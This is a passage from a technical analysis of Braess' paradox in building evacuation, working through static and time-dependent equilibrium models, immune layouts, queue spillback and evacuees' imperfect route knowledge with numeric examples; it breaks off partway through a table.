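d₀ = (wide length × narrow width × wide width) / (0.32 × (wide width − narrow width)).

Finally, they show that above d₀ the cross-link reduces the mean time, and that the reduction grows with the crowd. Below d₀ they assume the cross-link is empty, so it has no effect. The cross-link therefore does not increase the mean time in either case.

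In the example, d₀ is 60 × 1 × 4 / (0.32 × 3), or 250 people. At that crowd size, people start to take the detour, r–b–a–s. The algebra is correct for that route, including the size of the saving, but it leaves out the shortcut, r–a–b–s. Elsewhere in the paper the network has four routes, but the proof considers only three.

With 50 people and an empty cross-link, 25 people take each old route and get out in 22.5 seconds. A person who switches to the shortcut needs 6.5 seconds for the first narrow corridor, 2.5 for the cross-link and 6.5 for the second narrow corridor, or 15.5 in all. Switching therefore saves that person seven seconds if no one else switches, so the equal split is not a user equilibrium, and the proof compares the wrong two states.

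The proof does hold for layouts where the wide corridors are no longer than a narrow corridor and the cross-link combined. The shortcut then saves no time even in an empty building, so the detour is the only new route anyone might take. With the lengths the proof assumes, this condition means the wide corridors are at most twice as long as the narrow ones.

The layout of Wang and Lv's own trials falls just outside this safe group. Its wide corridors are 17.2 metres long, while a narrow corridor and the cross-link together measure 9.6 + 5 = 14.6 metres. The narrow corridors are 0.4 metres wide and the other three links 2 metres, so A is 0.4, B and C are 0.08, and G is 0.65 seconds. The harmful range is

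0.65/0.64 < D < 1.3/0.32,

or between about 1 and 4 people, and the delay is never more than 0.22 seconds. The smallest trial had ten people. Even at 1.25 metres per second, with the same intervals between people, the range would be about 3 to 13 people and a group of ten would lose only a quarter of a second each. From about 20 people upwards, the formula predicts that the cross-link helps through the detour, and for 60 people it saves about 3 seconds out of 21.

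Trials in this layout were therefore very unlikely to produce the paradox, whatever the participants did. Their negative results are weak evidence about buildings whose long corridors are several times as long as their short ones, and the proof cannot supply the missing evidence.

### Why very small and very large crowds escape

The harmful range has a lower and an upper limit for reasons that apply well beyond the five-link network. In an almost empty building, people don't delay each other and take the quickest route, so a new corridor either gives them a quicker one or leaves their old route as fast as before.

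In a very full building, waiting makes up nearly all of the travel time, so with linear link times, the time on each link is almost proportional to its load. When link times are exactly proportional to load, the delay each person causes others is a fixed multiple of that person's own travel time, and the user equilibrium is also the system optimum. Wang and Lv state this result for link times proportional to any power of the load, provided the power is the same on every link. A new link then cannot raise total travel time, because the crowd divides as a planner would choose, and a planner could leave the link empty. Real corridors always have some free-flow time, so this argument alone guarantees only that any harm becomes small relative to the total as the building fills.

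Nagurney proved in *The negation of the Braess paradox as demand increases* (2010) that if an added route has caused the paradox in a network, raising the demand by some finite amount will empty that route. Her proof follows the equilibrium as demand rises and shows that the number of people on the harmful route falls steadily. In Braess's network, the added route loses 9/13 of a traveller for each extra unit of demand. It carries 2 travellers at a demand of 6, so it empties at a demand of 8 8/9. The formula for z gives the same rate and limit.

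The theorem assumes linear travel times, a single start and destination, and that every route stays in use as demand changes. It also concerns one particular route, so in a building with many cross-passages, one may stop doing harm at 200 people while another starts to. A large crowd therefore doesn't guarantee that every passage is harmless. Nagurney treats the result partly as a warning about wasted construction, since a new link may go unused at the level of demand it was built for.

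### Layouts that cannot produce the paradox

Some layouts avoid the paradox whatever the lengths, widths and crowd size. *Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium* (Milchtaich, 2006) proved that a network with one starting point and one exit is immune to the paradox if and only if it is series-parallel. A designer can build a series-parallel network from single links by repeatedly joining pieces end to end or side by side. Three staircases from the same hall to the same lobby form such a network. So does a corridor that leads to a choice of two doors, then a lobby, and then a choice of two more doors.

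An architect can apply an equivalent test to a plan by tracing every route from start to exit and looking for a corridor that two routes use in opposite directions. If there is none, the network is series-parallel. The cross-link between a and b fails the test because the shortcut and the detour use it in opposite directions. Milchtaich also proved that every network that fails the test contains the five-link network, possibly with extra corridors added or single corridors divided into several.

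If a layout fails the test, some choice of link times would produce the paradox, but the actual link times may not. Chung, Young and Zhao, in *Braess's Paradox in Expanders*, point out that the theorem is of little practical use for recognising the paradox, because an engineer cannot choose the link times of an existing network. If a layout passes, the static model rules out the paradox for any link times, so no measurements are needed.

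The guarantee has three limits that matter for evacuations. The first is that it assumes everybody starts in the same place, and Milchtaich leaves open what happens with several starting points. In that case, a new door can increase the total evacuation time even in a very simple layout. For example, ten people are in a room whose exit takes ten minutes however many use it, and five are in another room whose exit takes as many minutes as there are people using it. The first group needs 10 minutes and the second 5, a total of 125 person-minutes. If a door opens between the rooms, people from the first room go through it until the second exit also takes ten minutes. Everybody now needs 10 minutes, so the total rises to 150 person-minutes. The five people in the second room each take five minutes longer and nobody gets out sooner, even though the network would be series-parallel if everyone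 started in the same room, whichever room that was.

This effect is milder than the original paradox, because not everyone is worse off and the clearance time stays at 10 minutes. But it meets the four conditions if total person-time is the measure, and connecting a quiet wing to a crowded one is common.

The theorem is also limited to identical people. Milchtaich shows that when people differ, a smaller class of networks is immune, namely those in which each route has a link that no other route uses. The following example adapts one of his, replacing tolls with locked doors. A crowd passes through two stages, each with a short passage that takes 2x minutes and a long one that takes 2 + x, where x is the share of the crowd in that passage. If everyone may use every passage, all take the short passage both times and need 2 + 2 = 4 minutes. If half the people have no key to the first short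 passage and the other half have no key to the second, each person takes one short passage and one long one, and needs 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 minutes. Giving everybody both keys therefore makes everyone slower, even though the network is series-parallel.

The third limit is that the model is static. *Braess's Paradox for Flows Over Time* (Macko, Larson and Steskal, 2010) shows that some series-parallel networks do exhibit the paradox once queues can grow over time.

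### How common harmful links are

Estimates of how often a network meets the conditions vary widely. In *The Prevalence of Braess' Paradox* (1983), Steinberg and Zangwill gave necessary and sufficient conditions for the paradox in general transport networks, under assumptions they considered reasonable, and concluded that it is "about as likely to occur as not occur".

Zverovich generated up to a million random five-link networks for each set of assumptions and found much lower odds. In typical cases, at most 10 percent of the networks showed the paradox at any level of demand. The share was 6 percent with link times that suit motorways and A-roads. The highest share in any simulation was 14 percent, when free-flow times were extremely uneven. When free-flow times were all similar, the share fell below one in a thousand, because a route through three links is then rarely faster than a route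 through two.

Part of the gap may come from different assumptions. When all three routes in the five-link network carry people, harm depends only on whether the slopes of the links on the shortcut have the larger product. If all the slopes come from the same random distribution, the chance of harm is roughly even. Zverovich's figures also include the many networks in which nobody would take the shortcut. However, they are based on a one-way cross-link. If people can walk the corridor in both directions, the odds double under the same assumptions, because either direction may be the harmful one. The odds of harm at a building's actual crowd size are lower than the odds that at least one crowd size would produce harm.

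Large networks seem to behave differently. Valiant and Roughgarden (2010) proved in *Braess's Paradox in large random graphs* that the paradox is likely in a natural model of random networks. As the number of junctions grows, it becomes almost certain that at some level of traffic, removing some set of links would reduce everyone's travel time by a constant factor. In their account, a large random network behaves much like Braess's four junctions. The middle has so many links that crossing it takes almost no time, as with an instant cross-link, and the delays occur near the start and the destination. *Hierarchical Traffic Networks* (2026) cites this as support for using the five-link network as a benchmark.

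An architect has less freedom than the theorem assumes, because the theorem relies on choosing the level of traffic and removing many links at once. It also requires a dense network. With 400 junctions, each would need links to more than about 20 others. Chung and colleagues extended the result to much sparser networks that are expanders, meaning that any group of junctions has many neighbours outside the group. The start and the destination must also have many links, in roughly equal numbers.

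Buildings rarely resemble the random networks in these theorems. Most junctions in a floor plan join three or four corridors, and often only a few corridors connect one wing to the next, so a large group of junctions may have very few neighbours outside it. The theorems therefore give little reason to expect the paradox in an ordinary building. A large concourse with dozens of parallel passages and frequent connections between them comes closer to their assumptions, but its passages are not random either, and most lead only to the nearest junction.

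## When queues build up over time

The static formula calculates the delay in each corridor separately, so it counts two waits for a person who walks through two equally narrow corridors in a row. But in a real queue, if the first corridor releases one person a second and the second can take one person a second, nobody waits at the second, because each person reaches it just as the one in front moves on.

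The difference can reverse a result. In the building with four ranges, the static formula gave 50 people a mean time of 25.5 seconds by the shortcut, including 8 seconds of waiting in each narrow corridor and 2 in the cross-link. If people wait only once, the mean time falls to 15.5 seconds. The same correction lowers the time by the old routes, with the cross-link closed, from 22.5 seconds to 21.5, so all the predicted harm to this crowd came from counting one wait more than once.

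The paradox can still occur after the correction, because the first narrow corridor slows only the people who walk through it. Others can reach the second narrow corridor by a different route, and a queue then forms there. Finding out when this happens requires a model that tracks people's movements over time.

### Links with queues

In a flow over time, people enter links at definite moments and queue when more arrive than a link can pass. The usual version goes back to the economist William Vickrey, who introduced it for road traffic in 1969. Each link has a free-flow time τ and a capacity c, which is the number of people it can take per second. When people arrive faster than that, a queue forms at the entrance, and they enter in the order in which they came. Someone who finds z people in the queue needs

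z/c + τ seconds

to reach the other end. With 20 people ahead, a capacity of one person a second and a free-flow time of 10 seconds, that makes 30 seconds.

In a user equilibrium of this model, people choose routes as if they knew every queue they would meet, including those that have not formed yet when they set out. The model therefore assumes even more foresight than the static one. Macko and colleagues identify an equilibrium by checking that nobody overtakes anybody, a condition that Ronald Koch and Martin Skutella proved equivalent to the usual definition. If someone who set out later got out first, the person overtaken could have taken the same route, stayed in front and got out sooner.

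People therefore leave in the order they came, and nobody's exit time depends on the people behind them. The fortieth person gets out at the same moment whether the crowd numbers 40 or 4,000. Olver, Sering and Vargas Koch (2021), in *Continuity, Uniqueness and Long-Term Behavior of Nash Flows Over Time*, proved that journey times at equilibrium are unique and change continuously with the network's data. Comparing a building before and after a change therefore gives a definite answer, and a small error in measuring a door's capacity cannot make anyone's exit time jump.

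### One evacuation in three phases

This example uses the five-link network again. The narrow links r–a and b–s can each pass one person a second and have a free-flow time of 10 seconds. The wide links r–b and a–s each take 40 seconds, the cross-link takes 10 seconds, and none of these three ever has a queue. For now, people can walk the cross-link only from a to b. Three people a second arrive at r.

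Without the cross-link, half the people take each old route. Each second, 1.5 people arrive at each narrow link but only one can pass, so the wait grows by half a second every second. The nth person reaches r after n/3 seconds, waits n/6 seconds, walks for 50 seconds, and gets out n/2 + 50 seconds after the start.

With the cross-link open, the shortcut r–a–b–s takes only 30 seconds in an empty building, and the evacuation goes through three phases.

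| Arrival at r | Routes that people choose | Journey time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 s (people 1–30) | all take the shortcut | rises from 30 to 50 s |
| 10 to 20 s (people 31–60) | one a second takes the shortcut, two a second take r–b–s | rises from 50 to 70 s |
| after 20 s (people 61 onwards) | half take r–a–s, half take r–b–s | starts at 70 s, rises by 0.5 s per second |

In the first phase, three people a second arrive at r–a, which can pass one a second. After 10 seconds, 20 people are waiting there, and the shortcut takes 20 + 30 = 50 seconds. The route r–b–s also takes 50 seconds, because people coming through the cross-link reach b–s at exactly the rate it can pass, so nobody is waiting there.

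Once r–b comes into use, the two routes stay equally fast only if the wait at r–a stays at 20 seconds. One person a second therefore joins that queue, and the other two take r–b. The two streams meet at b, where three people a second now arrive at a link that lets through only one. The wait there grows from zero to 20 seconds.

Someone who arrives at r after 20 seconds would therefore wait 20 seconds in each of the shortcut's two queues and need 70 seconds in total. The route r–a–s also takes 70 seconds (20 + 10 + 40), so people start using the link a–s. From then on, the queues at both narrow links grow together, and newcomers avoid the shortcut because it passes through both.

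The first 60 people all leave by b–s, one a second, so the nth of them gets out after 30 + n seconds. Each later person gets out after 60 + n/2 seconds, which is 10 seconds later than without the cross-link. People start leaving by b–s after 30 seconds instead of 50, so 20 more people have left that way by the 90-second mark. But nobody leaves by a–s until then, instead of from 50 seconds, so 40 fewer have left that way. In total, 20 fewer people are out, and at two people a second the two exits need another 10 seconds to make up the difference.

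If a planner directed the first 20 people who came through r–a onto the shortcut and everyone after them onto a–s, 120 people would still clear the building in 110 seconds, as they do without the cross-link. Their mean journey time would fall from 60 seconds to 56.7.

### Who gains and who loses

The next table compares free choice with and without the cross-link. Clearance time starts when the first person arrives at r, and each person's journey time starts when they arrive there themselves. Counting every journey from a common start would increase both mean journey times by the same amount.

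| People | Clearance without (s) | Clearance with (s) | Mean journey without (s) | Mean journey with (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 65 | 60 | 52.5 | 40 |
| 60 | 80 | 90 | 55 | 50 |
| 90 | 95 | 105 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| 120 | 110 | 120 | 60 | 62.5 |

The fortieth person gets out after 70 seconds with or without the cross-link. In a crowd of fewer than 40, the cross-link helps everybody. Between 40 and 90 people, it lowers the mean exit time but delays the last person, and above 90 it increases both times. With 60 people, whether the building is better with the cross-link therefore depends on whether the danger is a deadline or steady exposure to thin smoke.

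As in the static model, the cross-link does not slow the evacuation of a very large crowd if people can also walk it from b to a. The journey time on the old routes reaches 90 seconds with the 180th person, and from then on some people take the detour r–b–a–s, where they meet no queue. The delay to the last person then shrinks, and with more than 240 people the cross-link shortens the clearance time.

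These figures treat people as a fluid, so a flow of 1.5 people a second can take a corridor. Colombo, Holden and Marcellini (2020), in *On the Microscopic Modeling of Vehicular Traffic on General Networks*, simulated individual cars on the same five-link layout, each adjusting its speed to the car in front. They started with an empty network and still found equilibria with the paradox, so the paradox can occur without a fluid model or a steady flow. In their model, a driver who sets out slightly later may also have to give way at a junction and arrive much later.

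### The arrival rate decides the delay

The 10-second delay follows from three quantities: the capacity c of each narrow link, the rate q at which people arrive, and the time S that the shortcut saves in an empty building.

In the first phase, the queue at r–a grows by q − c people per second, so the wait there grows by (q − c)/c seconds per second and reaches S after cS/(q − c) seconds. In the second phase, the wait at b–s grows at the same rate and takes equally long to reach S. At that point, 2cS/(q − c) seconds after the start, a person entering the network needs S seconds more than the free-flow time of an old route.

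Without the cross-link, each old route would have received q/2 people a second, and the wait would have grown by (q − 2c)/(2c) seconds per second. By the same moment it would have reached S(q − 2c)/(q − c). Subtracting this from S gives the delay:

c × S / (q − c).

In the example, it is 1 × 20/(3 − 1) = 10 seconds. After that, the waits grow equally fast in both buildings, so everyone who comes later has the same delay.

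The formula holds when q is greater than 2c, meaning that people arrive faster than the two narrow links together can pass them. The delay shrinks as the arrival rate rises. It is 4 seconds at six people a second, and zero if the whole crowd reaches r at once. In that case, the first 40 people get out sooner than they would without the cross-link, and nobody gets out later. An example is a crowd already packed into a foyer when the alarm sounds. The cross-link can be much worse for people who trickle out of offices on a long corridor.

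The worst case is a stream of people that the old routes could have handled without a queue. At two people a second, each person gets out in 50 seconds without the shortcut. With it, the queues grow until each adds 20 seconds, then stay that long because people now arrive exactly as fast as the building can release them. Everyone who arrives after the first 40 seconds needs 70 seconds to get out. The delay equals the full saving that the shortcut offered, whereas the static model limited it to half that saving. The same delay eventually appears at any rate between one and two people a second. At one person a second or fewer, nobody queues, and everyone takes the shortcut and gets out in 30 seconds.

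A tiny difference in the arrival rate separates "nobody queues" from "everybody needs 70 seconds", which looks like a sudden jump. But at 1.1 people a second the queues take 400 seconds to reach their full length, so only a crowd of more than 440 would feel the full delay. Dahlmeier, Paschmanns and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimizing the Steady-State Travel Time of Nash Flows over Time* that this pattern is general when the network can pass the whole stream. The lasting journey time changes only when a capacity crosses certain thresholds, and close to a threshold where it changes, the time needed to settle can grow without limit. They also give a small network in which widening one link raises the lasting journey time from 3 at a capacity of 0.1 to 4 at 0.3, then lowers it to 2 at 1.1.

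When people arrive faster than the network can pass them, the journey time never levels off. Dahlmeier and colleagues cite a formula for its long-run growth, q/K − 1 seconds per second, where q is the arrival rate and K is the highest rate the whole network can sustain. In the three-phase example this is 3/2 − 1, or half a second per second, with or without the one-way cross-link. Since a new link cannot lower K, it cannot make the journey time grow faster in the long run. The harm to an overloaded crowd comes from time lost early on, which becomes a smaller share of the total time as the crowd grows.

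### Immune layouts that lose their immunity

Series-parallel layouts are no longer guaranteed to avoid Braess' paradox once queues can grow. Macko and colleagues' smallest example has three junctions, and a version with round numbers shows how it works.

A long corridor leads from a hall to the exit. A short passage leads from the hall to a lobby, and a second long corridor leads from the lobby to the exit. Each corridor takes 60 seconds to walk, and the passage takes negligible time. The first corridor can pass three people a second, while the passage and the second corridor can each pass two. If five people a second arrive in the hall, all of them get out in 60 seconds without waiting.

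Now a door opens from the lobby straight to the outside. It takes no time to walk through but passes only one person a second. For the first 15 seconds everyone heads for it, and queues form at the passage, where five people a second arrive and two get through, and at the door, where two arrive and one gets through. After 15 seconds the route through the door takes 60 seconds, and most newcomers switch to the long corridor from the hall. They arrive at 3.75 a second, slightly more than the corridor can pass, so a queue forms there as well.

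After 51 seconds, newcomers can expect a 60-second wait at the door, so people in the lobby start to use the second corridor and the queues stop growing. From then on, the wait at the passage stays at 9 seconds, because five people a second still arrive and the building can pass exactly five. Everyone who comes later needs 69 seconds instead of 60. Many of them wait at the passage and then walk down the long corridor from the lobby. Before the door opened, they could have reached that corridor without waiting.

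The harm here is modest and comes late. With the door, the first 75 people get out sooner, and total person-time is lower for crowds of up to about 415.

Macko and colleagues measured the harm by the longest journey time anyone experiences, and found that the harm can be far more severe than in the static model. They proved that removing links from a network with n junctions can shorten the longest journey by a factor as close as one likes to n − 1. In the static model, the factor is at most n/2, rounded down. With three junctions, extra links can therefore almost double the longest journey, although they can do no harm in the static model.

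Such extreme ratios have little bearing on evacuations, because they need closely matched capacities and a very long stream of people. Suppose 111 people arrive each minute, and the door can pass 100 a minute, the passage and the second corridor 101, and the corridor from the hall 10. If the long corridors take one minute, the door eventually raises the journey time from 60 seconds to about 109, but this takes 99 minutes and some 11,000 people. For a crowd of that size, the clearance time rises from 100.2 minutes to 101.0, an increase of less than one percent.

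The direction of movement matters too. In the static model, a network that shows the paradox also shows it when everyone walks the other way, but Macko and colleagues proved that this is not always true with queues. If people start at the outside end of the three-junction layout and walk to the hall, no choice of lengths and capacities produces the paradox. They choose a route only at the start, and the routes then merge without dividing again.

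### Which layouts stay immune

That observation holds in general. Macko and colleagues conjectured which layouts are immune to the paradox, and Chen, Deng and Wang (2026) proved the conjecture in *Network Topology That Excludes Braess's Paradox and Maintains Monotonicity*. An immune layout is a chain of one or more parts. People may choose among several links at the start of each part, but every junction after that has only one way onward until all the routes merge at the end of the part.

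An architect can check a plan by marking every point where a person heading for the exit has a choice. The layout is immune if and only if every route passes through all of these points. Three parallel staircases are immune, and so are two pairs of doors with a lobby between them. The three-junction layout is not, because people in the lobby have a choice and the corridor from the hall bypasses the lobby. The five-link network also fails, because people have a choice at a and the route r–b–s bypasses a.

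The proof starts by assigning people to the shortest routes until these are full, then to the next shortest, until the routes can carry everyone who arrives. Chen and colleagues show that in an immune layout, the longest journey at equilibrium takes exactly as long as the free-flow times of the last route needed in each part of the chain, added together. If a link is removed, the remaining routes cannot carry everyone with a shorter last route, so the longest journey cannot get shorter.

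This works for two reasons. First, the bottleneck within a part only moves towards the exit, and people who have passed it do not queue again, so the useless wait at the passage cannot arise. Second, when people enter a part at a steady or rising rate, they leave it at a rate that never falls, so the next part also receives people at a steady or rising rate.

The theorem has limited use in evacuation planning. It assumes one starting point, one exit, and an inflow that is constant or rises in steps without exceeding the network's capacity. It compares the longest journey time in an endless stream of people with and without a given link. When people arrive faster than the building can release them, as the 120 people in the three-phase example do, this time would be infinite in both cases, so the comparison is uninformative. The theorem also does not cover mean journey times, and it does not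 directly apply to a crowd that has left before the queues settle.

In the simplest immune layout, where separate corridors lead from one hall to the outside, an extra corridor cannot delay anybody, however large the crowd. This follows without the theorem, because each person takes whichever corridor gets them out soonest and the extra one only takes people off the others. For chains with several parts, immunity is plausible when the crowd is too large for the exits, but it does not follow from the proof.

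### Does a crowd that arrives faster clear sooner?

Another long-standing problem is whether faster arrivals can increase the clearance time. In the three-phase example, 120 people clear the building in 120 seconds if they arrive at three a second, in 114 seconds at six a second, and in 110 seconds if they all arrive at once. José Correa, Andrés Cristi and Tim Oosterwijk conjectured that, in every network, the last person never gets out later when the same number of people arrive at a higher constant rate.

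They studied the price of anarchy and proved that the clearance time at equilibrium is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the shortest possible if the arrivals can be slowed to a suitable rate. If the conjecture had held, speeding the arrivals up again could not have lengthened the clearance time, so the bound would have covered faster arrivals too. Then, by the argument that gave a limit of one third in linear static networks, no added link could have lengthened the clearance time by more than 58 percent.

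The conjecture is false in general. Dahlmeier and colleagues report that Correa published a counterexample in October 2026, and that the series-parallel case is still open. In some networks, therefore, a crowd gets out later because it arrived faster, and holding people back on their floors would empty the building sooner. The counterexample does not refute the bound of 1.58, but the proof that relied on the conjecture no longer covers every network.

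Chen and colleagues proved the conjecture for all layouts that are immune to the paradox, so the bound holds there. Free route choice can still be inefficient in these layouts. *On the Price of Anarchy in Packet Routing Games with FIFO* (2025) gives examples in which the clearance time comes arbitrarily close to 1.58 times the shortest possible, even in a chain of parallel links. Assigning routes in such a building could save considerable time, but closing a link would not shorten the longest journey that a steady stream produces.

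### Queues that block other routes

In Vickrey's model a queue takes up no room, so 500 people can wait for a door without getting in anyone's way. *Nash Flows over Time with Spillback and Kinematic Waves* (2018) calls this a huge drawback and limits how many people each link can hold. A full link admits new people only as fast as others leave it. Everyone else has to wait on the link before it, which researchers call spillback, and the queue there also delays people who are going elsewhere.

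Spillback can make a new link harmful in a layout as simple as a fork. Knoop, Hoogendoorn and van Arem, in *A paradox in dynamic traffic assignment*, describe a road that continues into a link with ample capacity. A planner then adds a second link at the end of the road, slightly faster but with too little capacity for all the traffic. (Their formula makes the new link slower, apparently by a slip of sign, since the argument needs it to be faster.)

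In a building, the road might be a corridor that leads to a wide staircase. Two people a second come along the corridor. The staircase can take three people a second, and leaving that way takes 30 seconds. Leaving by a new side door takes 25 seconds, but only one person a second can get through. If the people waiting for the door had somewhere to stand, the door would do no harm, because once five people were queueing, the five-second wait would cancel the time saved and the others would take the stairs.

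If the queue fills the corridor instead, nobody behind can reach the stairs. The person at the front could take them, but waits a moment for the door because that route is five seconds faster. The whole crowd therefore leaves the corridor at one person a second instead of two. With 120 people, the last one gets out 55 seconds later than before the door opened, and the delay grows for as long as people keep arriving. The fork is one of the layouts that Chen and colleagues proved immune to the paradox, but their proof assumes that queues take up no room.

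As a remedy, Knoop and colleagues suggest making the first stretch of the new link wide, so that its queue forms beyond the fork. People bound for the other link can then get past the queue, and more people choose that link as the wait grows. In the building, this would mean putting the narrow door at the end of a side lobby instead of in the corridor wall.

For larger networks, Israel and Sering (2020), in *The Impact of Spillback on the Price of Anarchy*, proved that with spillback, removing links can improve an equilibrium by an arbitrarily large factor. They also found networks in which spillback speeds up the equilibrium, so a model that omits it can also be too pessimistic. With spillback, journey times may never settle. Ziemke, Sering and Nagel (2023) give an example with a constant inflow in which people keep changing their routes through infinitely many phases, which cannot happen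 when queues take up no room.

How much this applies to people on foot depends on the width of the space where they wait. In the three-phase example, 20 people are standing at r–a after 10 seconds. In a large hall, people heading for r–b can walk round them. In a corridor two metres wide, they may have to join the queue, which leaves r–b half empty when the crowd needs it.

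## What evacuees know about the routes

In the three-phase evacuation, people chose routes as if they could foresee every queue. Real evacuees know less: they may misjudge how long a route takes, not know that it exists, or see how crowded it is now but not how crowded it will be when they get there. Some of these gaps in knowledge make a new corridor slow the evacuation in buildings where well-informed people would not use it, while others prevent a slowdown that a new corridor would otherwise cause.

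### Misjudging how long a route takes

Wardrop's criterion is met when nobody could get out sooner by changing route. Daganzo and Sheffi (1977), in *On Stochastic Models of Traffic Assignment*, extended this criterion to define the stochastic user equilibrium, in which nobody believes they could get out sooner by changing route.

Wang and Lv multiply the true time of each route by a random error. With a standard assumption about how the errors vary, the chance that a person takes route i is

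pᵢ = τᵢ^(−θ) / Σⱼ τⱼ^(−θ),

where τᵢ is the route's true time and the sum runs over all routes. The number θ measures how well people judge. At θ = 0 they choose at random, and as θ grows the result approaches the ordinary user equilibrium. The true times depend on how many people take each route, so a modeller has to find a split that produces the same times that produced the split.

Wang and Lv found that θ = 4.5 best fitted the mean times in their trials. At that value, 4 percent of people choose a 20-second route over a 10-second one, and 39 percent choose an 11-second route over a 10-second one. The model multiplies each time by an error, so only the ratio of the times matters, and people confuse 100 and 110 seconds as often as 10 and 11. In the older kind of model, which adds the error, people would confuse 10 and 20 seconds as often as 100 and 110 because only the difference matters.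 Wang and Lv preferred relative errors because they wanted to apply a value of θ from a small trial to a large building.

With θ = 4.5, the model predicts that the cross-link in the trial layout raises total person-time when fewer than about 20 people are inside. In runs where evacuees had full knowledge of the routes, the cross-link did not raise total person-time at any crowd size tested.

### Ten people and a corridor they do not need

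An example with ten evacuees shows where the extra time comes from. With Wang and Lv's constants, x people take 2.4 + 0.4x seconds to get through a narrow corridor, 4.3 + 0.08x seconds through a wide one and 1.25 + 0.08x seconds through the cross-link.

Without the cross-link, five people take each old route and need 4.4 + 4.7 = 9.1 seconds. If the cross-link opens and everyone knows the times, nobody uses it. The shortcut through both narrow corridors would take 10.05 seconds even with the cross-link empty, and the detour through both wide ones would take 10.65.

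People who misjudge times with θ = 4.5 divide differently. The numbers below are averages, so they include fractions of a person.

| Route | People | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The two old routes together | 6.5 | 9.15 |
| Shortcut (r–a–b–s) | 1.9 | 10.3 |
| Detour (r–b–a–s) | 1.6 | 10.8 |

The mean rises to about 9.6 seconds. About a third of the people have switched to a route more than a second slower than the one they left.

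The stochastic model predicts a half-second delay for ten people. This is weak support for a warning, because the model's error in predicting the mean times in the trials is larger, at 0.79 seconds (root mean square). The ordinary user equilibrium with the same constants has an error of 0.90 seconds, but it better predicts how people divided among the routes.

Wang and Lv's term for this, "limited knowledge", is also questionable, because their participants had walked through the whole area before the trials. The value 4.5 therefore describes people who had just seen every corridor. First-time visitors would probably do worse, and in the model more of them would then take the slow routes.

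### Braess' paradox, or the cost of a bad option?

Wang and Lv classify the result as Braess' paradox, which is defensible. A stochastic user equilibrium is a kind of equilibrium, since nobody sees a reason to change routes. All four routes now take longer than 9.1 seconds, so even people who stay on the old routes lose a little time. The delay comes from people changing routes rather than physical obstruction, so the rerouting condition holds. A planner who trusted the model would also reach the usual conclusion to keep the corridor closed.

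However, the equilibrium condition is not met, because three or four of the ten could have got out more than a second sooner by taking another route. Congestion also plays only a small part. If people could not delay one another at all, and the routes always took 9.1, 10.05 and 10.65 seconds, misjudgement would still raise the mean to 9.54 seconds, producing about four fifths of the increase.

Shrinking the errors leads to the same conclusion. With errors half as large (θ = 9), the cross-link adds 0.36 seconds instead of 0.53, and with errors a tenth as large, it adds about a hundredth of a second. This delay disappears as people learn the true times, unlike the delay to the ten travellers. Most of the delay in this model therefore comes from offering people a bad option, and a clear sign at the junction would remove that part.

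Misjudgement can also hide a real paradox. In the building with four ranges, 50 well-informed people all take the shortcut and need 25.5 seconds, compared with 22.5 when the cross-link is closed. If the same 50 people misjudge times with θ = 4.5, only about half take the shortcut, and the mean is about 22.5 seconds, almost the same as with the link closed. Those who wrongly stay on the old routes take three or four seconds longer than the people on the shortcut, but they keep the second narrow corridor from filling up. This protection is unreliable, because with 100 people in the same building the mean is 29.3 seconds with misjudgement and 29.2 without it, and closing the cross-link would bring both down to 27.5.

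An engineer who runs only the stochastic model could therefore close a corridor that needs a sign instead, or approve one that slows the evacuation once people know the building. Running both models on the same layout would distinguish the two cases.

### When routes overlap

The formula for pᵢ treats every route as a separate option, even if two routes are the same for most of their length. Suppose a staircase and a corridor both lead outside in 30 seconds, and half the people take each. Replacing the corridor's last door with two doors side by side creates three routes of 30 seconds. The formula then assigns a third of the people to each, so the corridor's share rises from a half to two thirds, even though nobody in the hall would change their mind because of the second door.

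Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It follows from drawing a separate error for each route. A person who overestimates how long a corridor takes should do so for every route that uses it, but the model draws the errors for those routes independently.

All the routes in the five-link network overlap, so the flaw affects the ten-person result too. The cross-link route and the old route r–a–s both begin with the corridor r–a, so a person choosing between them can only misjudge what comes after it. From a, the old route takes another 4.7 seconds and the cross-link route 5.65. If people compared only the remaining times, with the same θ, about 30 percent of those at a and about 20 percent of those at b would cross. About a quarter of the crowd would then use the cross-link instead of a third, and the predicted harm would be smaller.

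In larger networks, the distortion grows with the number of routes that pass through the same place. Wang and Lv attribute the crowding on three central links in their shopping mall model to this distortion.

### Routes that are good enough

People may also know that another route is slightly faster and not bother to change. Traffic models treat this as bounded rationality, an idea that the economist Herbert Simon introduced and that Mahmassani and Chang brought into traffic modelling in 1987, according to *Formulation, existence, and computation of boundedly rational dynamic user equilibrium* (Han, Szeto and Friesz, 2014). Travellers have an "indifference band" whose width, ε, researchers estimate from surveys or observed traffic. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) defines the resulting equilibrium as one in which every route in use takes at most ε longer than the fastest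 one. The ordinary user equilibrium always meets this condition, but many other splits of traffic may also meet it.

That makes the effect of a new link harder to determine, because several outcomes may be possible both before and after it opens. Suppose the ten travellers ignore any saving of four minutes or less. Before the cross-link opens, they may divide 5–5, 6–4 or 7–3, with a mean time between 15 and 15.8 minutes. After it opens, the 5–5 split with nobody on the cross-link is still stable, because the first person to try it would save exactly four minutes. But it is also stable for all ten to use the cross-link, and the trip then takes 20 minutes. Starting from the 5–5 split, the new link may therefore add five minutes to the mean time or leave it unchanged.

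In *Braess paradox under the boundedly rational user equilibria* (2014), Di, He and colleagues derived conditions that relate the paradox to the width of the band and the level of demand, according to *Hierarchical Traffic Networks*.

The outcome of an evacuation depends on which routes people initially choose. Office workers who go down the same stairs every day start from the old split, and a wide enough band keeps them there. Visitors have no usual route. If they compare the routes on a floor plan, the cross-link looks nine minutes faster, which is far outside the band, so all ten take it.

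### Not knowing that a route exists

An added corridor cannot slow anyone down if nobody knows about it. In the ten-traveller network, if only four people know about the cross-link, they benefit from it, but if six know, even those six take longer than they did before it opened.

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016), in *Informational Braess' Paradox*, developed a general theory of how learning about more routes can slow travellers down. They divide travellers into groups that each know some of the links and can use only routes made of those links. At equilibrium, nobody can save time by switching to another route they know. The informational paradox occurs if one group learns of more links, the other groups learn nothing, and the first group's travel time increases. If there is only one group, telling it about a link has the same effect as building the link, so the informational paradox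 is the same as the ordinary one.

Their main example is easy to restate for a building. A hall has a main exit and two passages to a lobby, from which two more routes lead outside. There are 325 visitors and 100 staff.

| Link | Time for x people (seconds) | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Main exit | 0.6x | everyone |
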